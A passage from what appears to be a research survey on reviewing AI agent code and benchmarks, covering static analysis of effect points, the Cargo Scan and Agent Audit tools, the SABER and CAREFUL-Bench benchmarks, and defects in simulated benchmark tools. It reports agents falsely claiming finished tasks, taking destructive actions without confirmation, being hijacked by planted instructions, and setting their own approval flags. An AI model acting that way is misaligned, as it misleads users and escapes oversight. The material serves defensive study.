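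Reordering the files takes even less effort. Bacchelli's talk covers an experiment in which reviewers saw a test file either before or after the production code (the code that customers use) it tested. The group that saw the test first was "250 percent more likely" to find a bug in it, and both groups did equally well on the bugs in the production code. That figure is probably a comparison of odds too, because the talk describes the discount bug as 175% more likely to be found in first position, which matches the increase in odds, while the plain rate rose by 69%. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that putting tests first, known as test-driven review, didn't significantly change the overall number or quality of comments.

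Using reviews from IntelliJ IDEA, Bagirov and colleagues compared the alphabetical file list that reviewers had seen with one that put the largest changes first. They scored each order by taking 1 divided by the position of the first file that drew a comment, then averaging over all reviews. Putting the largest changes first raised the score only from 0.538 to 0.560, although the score rose from 0.448 to 0.538 when they counted only commented files in Kotlin, one of the project's languages. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the alphabetical order influenced where reviewers commented.

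Size is a poor guide to harm, however. Ordering files by size would put a 300-line change to the shop's reply formatter above a one-line change that removes the conversion from dollars to cents. The results for position suggest putting the files on effect paths first. The programmer who made the change can do this without a new tool by using the pull request description to list which files to read first.

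### Do AI reviewers look in the same places?

AI tools now review many pull requests, and some comment on very different things than human reviewers do. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, and the developers' replies. About 76% of the comments concerned what the code did and 24% maintenance, almost exactly the reverse of the classic figures for human reviewers.

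Developers rejected 56% of the comments in the sample. About a quarter of the sample were false alarms, which took up developers' attention. The share that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. The sample may not be typical, because it includes only comments that received a reply, fewer than a tenth of the total.

Studies disagree about how well AI code reviewers cover security. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), four AI tools raised security issues about as often as people did, but raised design, documentation and maintenance issues much less often. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, 2.0% of AI comments concerned security, compared with 19.1% of human comments. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) judged GitHub's tool ineffective at finding known vulnerabilities, but that test is more than a year old and may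 not apply to the current version. The tools and code differed between studies, so a company would have to plant a few bugs in its own code to learn what its AI reviewer misses.

Many software projects now contain instruction files, which tell a coding agent which commands to run and which files to leave alone. A careless line in one of these files can change everything the agent does in that project, and no compiler or ordinary test will catch it. Yang and colleagues collected 2,870 pull requests that added or changed such files, and found that about 72% received no substantive review of the instructions. They included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, so the true share could be higher.

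On these files, AI reviewers tended to comment on what was easy to see. Surface structure made up 19.0% of their concerns, compared with 2.8% of human reviewers' concerns. Completeness and factual correctness made up 5.4% of the AI reviewers' concerns and 24.6% of the human reviewers'. Yang and colleagues then gave three AI review tools the full projects. The tools raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,962 concerns from the original reviews.

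That is a very low score, but it measures agreement with earlier reviewers, so a tool would get no credit for finding a serious problem they had all missed. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, also ran on models that are no longer their makers' strongest.

One concern in the collection was about a file that listed what a project's agent was allowed to do, including running a particular command-line tool. A maintainer warned that one of the tool's options could be "leveraged by a prompt injection", meaning that text planted by an attacker could get the agent to use it. In 69% of the pull requests, the instruction file came with changes to other files, typically four. A team could require a separate pull request for any change to an agent's instructions or permissions, so that reviewers don't read easier files first.

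## Program analysis that finds the code with outside effects

To read the files on effect paths first, reviewers need to know which files those are. A programmer could list them from memory for the shop's small agent, but this is much harder in a larger system, where a function that looks harmless may call another, three files away, that sends a payment. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can produce much of the list automatically.

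### Tracing a refund back to the model

Here is a simplified version of the shop's refund tool:

```
function refund(order_id, amount):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    if order.customer != logged_in_customer: stop
    if amount > order.price: stop
    if amount > 100: wait_for_employee()
    stripe_refund(order.payment_id, amount * 100)
```

An analysis tool starts with a list of operations that have outside effects, and then works backwards:

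1. It searches the code for calls to anything on the list. Here it finds `stripe_refund` on the last line, which is the effect point.
2. It traces the inputs to that call. The amount comes from `amount`, and the payment ID comes from an order that the code looked up with `order_id`. The model supplied both arguments.
3. It records the conditions that the program checks on the way. The three "if" lines are possible guards.
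4. It finds every function that calls `refund` and repeats the trace there, using a call graph, which is a map of which functions call which.

The call graph can reveal paths that nobody considered. If the shop kept its three checks in the parser instead, an overnight script that called `refund` directly would skip them all. Manadhata and colleagues used a similar search to find entry and exit points.

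The trace doesn't show whether the code is correct. The tool has no information about Stripe's units, so it would report the same path if the programmer had forgotten to multiply by 100. It also can't determine whether $100 is a sensible limit. If `stripe_refund` isn't on the list, the tool reports nothing.

### Cargo Scan's audit of Rust packages

The fullest test of this approach uses ordinary software. *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien et al., 2026) presents Cargo Scan, a tool for auditing packages in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. A Rust program may depend on hundreds of packages written by strangers, any of which could read private files or send data over the network.

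Cargo Scan counts as an effect anything a function does beyond what its input and output types show. There are three groups:

- Unsafe operations, which bypass some of Rust's memory checks. Calls to code in the language C are one example.
- System operations, such as opening a file, connecting to a network or starting another program.
- The creation of a function for later use, if that function may have effects of its own. The reviewer then checks it once, where the code creates it, and not at every place that might run it.

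Changing data in memory doesn't count as an effect by default, because Rust's types already show which functions can do it. This makes the analysis much simpler than it would be in most languages.

The reviewer looks at each effect and gives it one of three annotations:

| Annotation | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The surrounding code rules out harm | Reading the third item of a list after checking that the list has three |
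| Unsafe | The surrounding code allows harm | Reading the third item without that check |
| Caller-checked | It depends on how other code uses the function | Opening whatever file the caller names |

The function in the last row is harmless if its caller names a settings file, and dangerous if the caller names a user's private keys. When a reviewer marks an effect as caller-checked, Cargo Scan adds every caller to the list of places to inspect. Some real vulnerabilities have this structure, including one involving rust-embed, a package that was supposed to read files from only one directory. The function that read them relied on its callers to do the check, and a caller in another package didn't do it properly. Someone who audited either package alone could easily have missed the problem.

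Zoghbi and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most downloaded Rust packages. They found no dangerous effects in 3,434 of them. About 3% of the packages contained about 85% of all effects.

They also audited hyper, a popular library for web communication, and the packages it depends on. These 30 packages, including hyper, contain about 160,000 lines of code, and only 17 of them had effects that hyper could reach. In the median package, the auditors had to read 0.2% of the lines according to the paper's summary, or 0.4% according to its detailed results. If a function had an effect to inspect, all of its lines counted as read.

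The median understates the work. It is low probably because 13 of the packages needed no reading. The mean was 13.1%. In hyper itself, the auditors still had to inspect 30 functions totaling 1,453 lines.

In a more detailed audit of hyper and six other packages, 30.8% of effects were safe only in some contexts. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as a share of functions, not effects.) The relevant context was usually close by. To decide whether a caller-checked effect was safe, auditors looked at an average of 3.1 places in the code, including the effect itself.

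The auditors also saved work by having Cargo Scan make the cautious assumption that every effect in a dependency was caller-checked, then looking only at the effects that hyper could reach. For the same seven packages, this reduced the code they had to read from 4,292 lines to 3,145. A reviewer of an agent could likewise check which effects the agent can reach before auditing everything its libraries can do.

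### What the Rust results leave out

The 85% figure is less relevant to agents than it sounds. Calls to unsafe functions made up 86% of the effects in the scan, so the figure mostly reflects where Rust programmers bypass memory checks. File, network and process operations together made up less than 2%, and they may be spread much more evenly.

"No dangerous effects" also has a narrow meaning. The large scan examined each package alone, so a package that deletes files by calling another package could count as having no effects. Cargo Scan doesn't cover the scripts that some packages run when a programmer builds them, and a malicious author could put harmful code there.

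Zoghbi and colleagues did not measure how many effects Cargo Scan misses. *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check by comparing Cargo Scan with its own tool on two libraries that connect Rust to C. In one library, Cargo Scan found 228 calls to C where the other tool found 674. Cargo Scan's count rose to 646 with an option that expands macros, shorthand that a compiler replaces with full code. In the other library, Cargo Scan found 55 of 443 direct accesses to unchecked memory, probably because it couldn't parse some newer Rust syntax. The second tool's counts may also be imperfect, but the gaps are large enough to matter.

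Momeu and colleagues found that Cargo Scan reports no effects and exits normally when a package's settings lack a literal version number. A reviewer could mistake that for a clean result. One precaution is to plant a known effect in the code before each scan and check that the tool finds it.

It is also unclear whether reviewers who use Cargo Scan miss fewer vulnerabilities. Zoghbi and colleagues did the auditing themselves and measured lines of code, not the accuracy of the audit. They report anecdotally that the tool cut reviews of new packages at one company from several days to a few hours. Chromium OS reviewers missed many faulty access checks in code they approved, and a list of places to look wouldn't necessarily have helped them recognise the faults.

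Agents are harder to analyse than Rust packages. Most are written in Python, where a program can select at runtime which function to call. Agent frameworks do this routinely. For example, a programmer registers a refund function as a tool in one file, and the framework later runs it by name when the model calls the tool. An ordinary call graph may contain no link between the framework's code and the refund function.

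### A scanner for agent code

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that recognises 12 ways Python code can mark a function as a tool. It treats the function's arguments and the model's output as untrusted, then traces them to dangerous operations such as running a command or querying a database. It also searches for exposed passwords and checks MCP server settings for problems such as access to too many files.

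The scanner gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 for a finding inside a tool and 0.55 for one in an ordinary function. If the code appears to check or clean the input, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20. It hides findings below 0.30, so a finding inside a tool drops to 0.18 and is hidden unless something else raises the score. Code that only checks whether a value has the right type also triggers this reduction. That could hide a real problem, because a malicious command and a harmless one are both text.

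Zhang and colleagues compared their scanner with two general ones on 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities:

| Scanner | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Semgrep | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Bandit | 11 | 26 | 0 |

(Bandit's results add up to only 37 vulnerabilities, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

The lead is impressive, but it partly reflects the choice of test, which the researchers built themselves. Ten of the vulnerabilities were in MCP settings, which the general scanners don't interpret, and twelve were exposed credentials, so only about half of the test involves the kind of tracing in the refund example.

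Agent Audit also stops tracing at the end of each function. If the shop's refund tool passed the amount to a helper function that called Stripe, the scanner would not connect the tool to the Stripe call. The shop would probably also have to add Stripe's refund operation to the list of dangerous operations, since the examples Zhang and colleagues give run code or query databases.

### Identical commands with different risks

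Finding an effect point is only the start of judging its risk. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, illustrates this with three agent tools that contain the same operation, running a command on the computer. In outline, they look like this:

```
tool A(command):
    run(command)

tool B(command):
    command = "show today's date"
    run(command)

tool C(command):
    if command is in allowed_commands:
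        run(command)
```

A search for `run` gives three identical results, but the tools carry different risks. Tool A runs whatever the model supplies, which could include a command an attacker has slipped into a web page. Tool B ignores the model's input and always runs the same harmless command. Tool C's risk depends on its list of allowed commands, and a list that includes a program that deletes files offers little protection.

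The shop's effect points have the same problem. One line of code can email either a thank-you note or a customer's home address, and another can refund either $2 or $900. The type of effect doesn't show who controls the inputs, what the guards allow or how much is at stake, so reviewers can use an effect point to decide where to start reading, but not to judge the code.

Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, collects some of the missing context. For each sensitive operation, the tool looks for an agent-facing input that may reach the operation and for possible guards, such as an allowlist or a restriction on file paths. Cui ran it on 67 open-source agent projects in 51 minutes on a laptop. It identified 23,866 candidate operations and found a dependency on some input for 41.15% of them and a possible guard for 12.88%.

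The results varied widely between types of operation:

| Operation | Candidates | Dependency recovered | Possible guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling an external tool | 5,344 | 11% | 1% |
| Writing a file | 5,013 | 84% | 13% |
| Running a command | 2,722 | 34% | 12% |
| Deleting a file | 583 | 40% | 51% |
| Sending a message or email | 164 | 43% | 20% |

Cui warns against concluding from these figures that programmers guard deletions carefully and external tools hardly at all, because the figures also depend on what the analysis can recognise. AgentSecGraph traces data only locally, and its tracing is weaker for JavaScript and TypeScript than for Python, so a dependency may be missing from the results only because the tracing stopped. A possible guard is only code that looks like a check, and it may not work.

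Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours from 13 projects in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure to the developers, and 20 had guards or other constraints that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested. These cases were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often sensitive code is vulnerable, but they show that an agent can often reach a powerful operation without there being a flaw.

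In a further test on nine cases, AgentSecGraph's full output kept 91% of the relevant context, compared with 20% for a bare list of operations. This gap was almost inevitable, because a bare list leaves out inputs and guards. The share of sensitive operations that the tool finds would be a more useful figure. Cui prepared an inventory of 344 operations to measure that share, but had not finished checking the inventory independently and so reports no result.

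Even a perfect list could be too long to review. Projects with at least one candidate averaged 367. At five minutes per candidate, a reviewer would need about 31 hours, far more than the 12 hours in the shop example. Keeping only the candidates with a recovered dependency would reduce the time to about 13 hours, but would drop almost nine in ten calls to external tools.

Sorting by how hard an effect is to undo seems more promising. File deletions and messages together make up only 3% of the candidates, and reviewing them would take about an hour per project. The type of effect is useful for this first sort, as long as the reviewer then looks at the context. AgentSecGraph has no category for payments, so the shop would have to add one for refunds. Otherwise, a refund would probably appear under network access or external tools, among hundreds of harmless lookups.

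### Testing whether an attacker can reach the code

Some findings are false alarms because no outsider can reach the code, or because a guard blocks the attack. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Agent Audit on Langflow, a program for building agents, and could not confirm any of the vulnerabilities the tool reported. Among other things, the tool had flagged dummy passwords in test files.

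Their own system, AgentLens, adds a test run to the static analysis. It maps the agent's components and marks suspected weaknesses and guards. Then it looks for paths from entry points for outside text to dangerous operations. For each path, a language model writes a realistic multi-turn conversation that might trigger the problem. AgentLens runs the agent on that conversation and checks whether a security violation occurs.

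AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow and eight in Aider, a coding assistant in which Agent Audit confirmed three. Across five coding agents, the researchers started with 535 components marked as weak, from which they found 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. The agent Goose had 303 of the marked components but only 12 of the paths. A reviewer who checked every marked component could therefore spend a lot of time on code that matters little.

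However, failing to trigger a problem doesn't prove that the code is safe. In a test by Lv and colleagues, AgentLens found only 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw. An older tool, AgentFuzz, traced 171 chains of calls to dangerous operations in Aider, but none of its 30 test messages reached any of those operations. Someone relying on AgentFuzz alone might have concluded that Aider was safe. It makes sense to give unreached paths a lower priority, but not to remove them from the list.

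A vulnerability in Aider shows why a reviewer should also read the checks that guard code with outside effects. Aider asks the user for permission before it fetches a web page, but it didn't check whether the address belonged to an internal system. An attacker could write a file that described such an address as ordinary documentation, and the user might well approve the request.

### Actions that are harmless once

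Most of these tools examine one operation at a time, but repeating an acceptable action can also cause harm. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for loops in which an agent can keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. The analysis reported 74 such loops in 6,549 agent projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

One retry loop with no limit on the number of attempts was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added a message asking for a real one and tried again, so the loop could end only if the model returned a non-empty answer.

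Checking that a limit exists somewhere isn't enough to find these loops, because an outer loop can keep restarting an inner loop that has a limit. In the study, static analysis alone produced 340 candidates. A language model then discarded 266 of them but kept all 68 confirmed failures, which suggests that a model can be a useful second filter.

Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up large bills and tie up the model, and that five could exhaust the usage limits of external tools. They mention repeated outside effects as a risk but don't count any among the impacts they recorded.

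Repeated effects could be costly for the shop. A customer who bought a $900 sofa could ask for a $90 refund ten times. Each request would pass all three checks, and none would be large enough to need an employee. Stripe would stop the refunds only once they reached $900. The shop needs a guard that adds up earlier refunds on the same order. A search for loops might not reveal this gap, because the customer could make the ten requests on ten different days.

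### Effects in the code and effects on the label

Reviewers can also get a list of effects from the people who wrote the tools. The Model Context Protocol defines four hints for this purpose:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't change its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may do more than add things, for example by deleting or overwriting | True |
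| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments changes nothing further | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside systems, such as the web | True |

The defaults are cautious, so an application that follows them will treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. But the definition of "destructive" doesn't fit payments and messages well. A refund adds a record at Stripe and deletes nothing, so a developer could honestly label a refund tool as non-destructive. The same is true of a tool that sends email. An application that asked for confirmation only before destructive actions could allow both without asking, even though neither is easy to undo.

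Code analysis, unlike a label, doesn't depend on the honesty of the tool's author, but it needs the source code, which a company often doesn't have for a tool on somebody else's server. It may also show that a function sends a web request but not that the request moves money. The tool's author knows what the request does, but may describe it wrongly or change the code later without updating the label.

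Cui and Zhang and colleagues did not compare their results with declared labels, so their studies don't show how accurate the labels are. Only about half of Waghmare and Sufi's ratings stayed the same on a second look, which gives some reason for caution. Where the code is available, a reviewer can at least search for tools labeled read-only whose code writes or deletes something. A match is strong evidence that the label is wrong, but finding no match is weaker evidence that it is right, because the analysis may have missed the effect.

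### Holding effects at one commit point

Programmers can also make effects easier to find by putting them in one place. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that lets an agent work through a whole task before anything outside changes. File edits go into a temporary copy, while messages and other external actions wait in an "outbox". Cordon also records which results each action depends on. At the end, it checks the task as a whole, then either releases the effects or discards them.

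Recording where data came from helps with harm that comes from a combination of steps. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues, all of which are normal steps. Cordon can block the message even if the key no longer appears word for word, because it has recorded that the summary came from the logs. The shop could use the same method to stop a home address from the order search reaching a stranger's inbox.

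Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, and it stopped all of them before any harmful effect took place. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. But the researchers built those versions themselves and designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result doesn't imply that Cordon would stop every unfamiliar attack.

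Cordon's overhead seems moderate. When a person approved every risky task, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Delaying effects can also cause problems. The shop's model might write an email confirming a refund that is still in the outbox, and Stripe might then reject the refund. The shop would have to release the refund first and send the email only if the refund succeeded.

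Review is easier when one piece of code releases every refund, deletion and email, because static analysis then only has to check whether any other code calls Stripe, the account database or the email service. Any such call bypasses the checks. The reviewer still has to read the rules for releasing effects.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether Cordon saves review time. It covers only tools that run through it, and it relies partly on descriptions of what each tool reads, writes and sends, so a wrong description can weaken it. It depends less on descriptions for commands, because it records which files actually changed. Someone also has to review Cordon's own code, which is about 14,400 lines. That could be worthwhile for a company with thirty agents that all use the same commit point, but a shop with three effect points could probably get most of the benefit from one short function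 that every refund, deletion and email must go through.

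## Testing agents on consequential actions, and checking the tools in those tests

A reviewer can learn from source code what actions an agent can take, but not how often its model will take them. Researchers measure this by running agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The tools in a benchmark are usually simulated, so an agent can delete an account without hurting anyone.

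### Scoring the reply or the result

If the shop's agent tells a customer, "I've refunded your $40," a tester could score that reply or look for the refund in the payment records. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies "false success", where an agent reports finishing a task it didn't finish. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it.

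Advani analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one. In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failures were false successes, or about one in ten of all runs. In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. This may be because the simulated telecom customer can check the outcome independently, but one set of tasks isn't enough to be sure.

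Asking another model to read the transcript doesn't help much. Advani measured how often a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because they took a confident closing message as a sign of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better, though they still couldn't detect effects that the transcript doesn't record.

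### SABER: coding agents with something to break

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 716 tasks for coding agents. Each task starts in a fresh copy of a software project, inside an isolated container where commands change files and databases as they would on a real machine. A program compares the agent's commands, tool calls and changes with a list of harmful patterns. A language model then looks for harm that the program missed, but it can't overturn the program's findings. The language model supplied 30% of the harmful verdicts.

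Every task contains one of three traps:

- Planted instructions (289 tasks). A project file or a tool's output contains malicious text.
- Risky shortcuts (186 tasks). Nobody is malicious, but there is a dangerous way to do the job as well as a safe one.
- Warnings (241 tasks). The request sounds reasonable, but something in the project shows that carrying it out would be unsafe.

The table gives the percentage of runs with a harmful action. It leaves out runs where the agent made no progress or refused needlessly, so a model can't score well by doing nothing.

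| Model | All tasks | Planted instructions | Risky shortcuts | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7 | 43.7 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| GLM-5 | 71.0 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 63.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.4 | 69.4 | 64.0 | 85.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.7 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 87.8 |
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 69.3 | 81.3 |
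| Kimi-K2.5 | 76.1 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 85.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77.0 | 72.0 | 73.1 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 77.3 | 76.4 | 67.3 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.6 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.6 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 75.9 | 91.9 |

These rates are alarming, but every task contains a trap, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. The developers of these models also now have better ones. The most useful result is probably that agents caused harm almost as often with no attacker present (68% of runs on average) as with planted instructions (70%).

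Some agents detected the danger too late. In one task, a database script contained hidden commands to delete two tables. GPT-5.4 ran the script, deleting both tables, then detected what had happened and stopped. Stopping at that point is better than continuing, but the tables can't be recovered without a backup.

### CAREFUL-Bench: scoring each call by its effect

Checking only the final state can miss what an agent did along the way. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a popular benchmark of tool use, compares the final state of a simulated service with the correct one, so an agent that deletes a file and then recreates it can get full marks. The benchmark's simulated user also never answers questions, so an agent that asks before deleting something fails that step.

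In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) added a check on every call. They ran all 128 of the leaderboard's functions in its simulators, compared the state before and after, and found that 49 changed it. Two people and two language models then judged which of those 49 were destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. One vote was enough to classify a function as destructive, and 24 functions got at least one.

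To score an agent, a program replays its recorded calls. The agent fails if it made a destructive call that the task didn't need, or repeated an action such as posting the same message twice. No model judges the agent's conduct. Here are the average pass rates over 800 conversations:

| Model | Official score | Score with the effect check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |
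| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |

The other eight models passed fewer than 22% of conversations on either score. The order of the open models barely changed, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 overtook the official leader. The effect check lowered Llama-xLAM-2-8B's score most, from 72% to 50%, in the 200 conversations where the benchmark withheld a function the task needed. The model made 104 unneeded destructive calls in those conversations, compared with 48 in the 200 ordinary ones, because it substituted a destructive function for the missing one.

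Kovalenko and Redchych also tested the models with a scripted user who answers questions. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed six with every such call confirmed, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one, and the other models completed none, though Sonnet attempted only 178 of them. These results are less bad than they sound, because the users had asked for these actions and the researchers hadn't told the models to ask again. Someone who has just said "delete draft.txt" may not want to be asked to confirm it.

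### Does it help to tell the model what a tool does?

Kovalenko and Redchych found no clear benefit from labeling dangerous tools, though labels should help if models act carelessly because they don't know which tools are dangerous. They added the Model Context Protocol's hints, such as "destructive", to the description of every function and ran eight models again. No model's pass rate changed by a statistically significant amount. Unneeded destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five. However, the prompt included no instruction to use the hints.

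An earlier study by the same researchers did include such a rule. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built EffectWorld, a simulated office and a simulated online shop. Each tool has one of four types:

| Type | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Search products | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
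| Write | Change a delivery address | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Pay, refund, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

The prompt tells the agent to confirm before any irreversible action, and a program replays the calls to check that it did. Without extra training, the small model Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. The researchers then trained it and three other small models on office tasks, and tested them on shop tools they had never seen:

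| Model | Office tasks completed, before and after | Shop tasks completed, before and after | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53%, 99% | 74%, 83% | 7, then 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25%, 99% | 13%, 54% | 1, then 45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11%, 69% | 14%, 40% | 2, then 6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 4%, 99% | 8%, 35% | 2, then 39 |

Training made the models better at the shop tasks but also more likely to pay without asking. Part of that increase may come from the models reaching the checkout more often. This explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well, since it already completed most of the shop tasks before training.

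The researchers then added each tool's type to its description during training, and renamed some of the tools so that the model couldn't just memorise which names to be careful with. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance.

Neither study found that telling a model about effects clearly changed its behavior. A large model given both the labels and an explicit rule about them might do better, but neither study tested that combination. Until someone tests it, it seems safer for the shop to have the application's code check the label and pause every call to a destructive tool until a person approves it.

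### An audit of the benchmarks' own tools

Scoring the final state works only if the simulated tools change the state correctly. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested this assumption for 34 mutating tools (tools that change stored state) in four benchmarks. They treated each tool's description as a contract, wrote its terms as conditions that a program can test, and checked the tool's code and behaviour against them.

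One of the tools, in tau2-bench, adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description says that the line's status must be "Active". To test this, the checking program went through three steps:

1. It searched the simulated database for a line that broke the condition, and found a suspended line belonging to a customer.
2. It saved a copy of the database and asked the tool to add 40 GB to that line.
3. It compared the database with the saved copy. A correct tool would have returned an error and changed nothing. This one added the data, created a draft bill for $80 and reported success.

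The code did contain the check, but a programmer had disabled it by turning it into a comment, which the computer ignores.

None of the benchmark's reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, so the fault may never have affected a published score. To test whether the scoring program would detect an agent doing so, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution adds data, and inserted one step that suspends the line beforehand and another that reactivates it afterwards. All 1,120 sequences passed with the faulty tool, and all failed with the repaired tool, which rejects the request to add data. With the faulty tool, the benchmark would therefore reward an agent for billing a suspended line. The researchers wrote these sequences themselves, so the result doesn't show how often agents do this.

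The most serious case is in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent sends a request to change a record, the benchmark checks the request's format and returns a message that it was "accepted and executed successfully", but never changes the record. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent is not told about it.

The scoring program doesn't check the record either. In all 150 tasks that involve a change, it accepts the success message as evidence and checks what the agent requested. The published success rates for these tasks, which range from 0% to 71% across twelve models, therefore measure whether an agent can write the right request. That skill is useful to measure, but a reader could easily think the score shows that the agent updated the records correctly. An agent that tells a doctor "I've placed the order" is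 only repeating the tool's message. A more careful agent that reads the record afterwards would find no order and might sensibly try again.

Bellibatlu and colleagues count the false success message, rather than the missing write itself, as one of seven tool defects, and the scoring method as a separate flaw in the evaluator. The disabled check is another of the seven. The other five are less dramatic:

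| Benchmark | What the tool is for | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | Cancelling a flight reservation | It doesn't make the seats available again |
| AgentDojo | Changing a scheduled payment | It can make the payment recurring but can't undo that, and reports success either way |
| AgentDojo | Reserving a rental car | It doesn't store the end time, though its confirmation message repeats it |
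| AgentDojo | Inviting someone to Slack | It never uses the email address that the invitation should go to |
| MM-ToolSandbox | Using a payment app's social features | It ignores the requested sort order |

The researchers already knew about faults in two of the benchmarks when they chose them, so seven defects in 34 tools isn't a general defect rate. AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, gives a better estimate because they went on to check all 25 of its mutating tools. At least five behave differently from their descriptions. The two not in the table are a tool that updates a user's details and one that cancels events but leaves them visible in the calendar. A sixth tool looks faulty from its code, but the checking program crashed before testing it.

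### What the checker missed

People reading the code found seven of the eight original problems, and a simple search for suspicious patterns found the eighth. Where the audit's checking program could run, it mostly confirmed known problems, and the only new one it found was the calendar fault.

Bellibatlu and colleagues planted 51 faults in real tools to measure how many the program misses. It detected 11 and missed 33, and the other seven ended in errors or couldn't be tested. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract covered the fault but no test call revealed it. In a set of simpler practice tools, the program missed 225 of 229 faults. It also couldn't test 96 of the 180 conditions written for tau2-bench.

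The program's reports are worth investigating, but a clean result is very weak evidence that there are no faults. All 25 of its reports on planted faults were correct, though it also flagged two of five cases that the researchers had designed to look suspicious without being faulty.

### Do earlier audits examine the tools?

Bellibatlu and colleagues also surveyed earlier audits of benchmarks. They could check the published fault categories of three projects, 27 in total. These audits covered areas such as task instructions, reference solutions and scoring, but no category covered a tool that reports a change it never made.

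This is more direct evidence than the studies of human code review, which didn't measure whether reviewers neglect code that acts on the world. It suggests that even professional auditors of agent tests can fail to examine the action code. But three lists of categories are a small sample, and an auditor may look at code that no category mentions. The researchers who did the survey were also presenting a new method, so they had a reason to look for a gap. One earlier project, ToolFuzz, did test tools against their documentation, although it looked for crashes and wrong answers rather than missing changes.

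Real tools have similar problems, although simulated tools may also get less care than ones that handle real money. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with their code, and judged 9.93% inconsistent. The most common problem was a description that promised more than the code does, which is usually a nuisance rather than a danger. Other cases were more worrying, such as descriptions that didn't mention that the tool changes stored data or sends it elsewhere. The 9.93% figure isn't comparable with AgentDojo's five in 25, because the two studies used different definitions and methods.

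Guards can fail in ways that testers will miss if they always have a person ready to approve actions. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examines how MCP tools with destructive effects ask for approval. In one group of 168 tools, 130 will still run if the application has no way to pass the request to a person. Thirty of these proceed without approval, and the other 100 accept a flag that the model can set itself.

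### Should reviewers study the model first?

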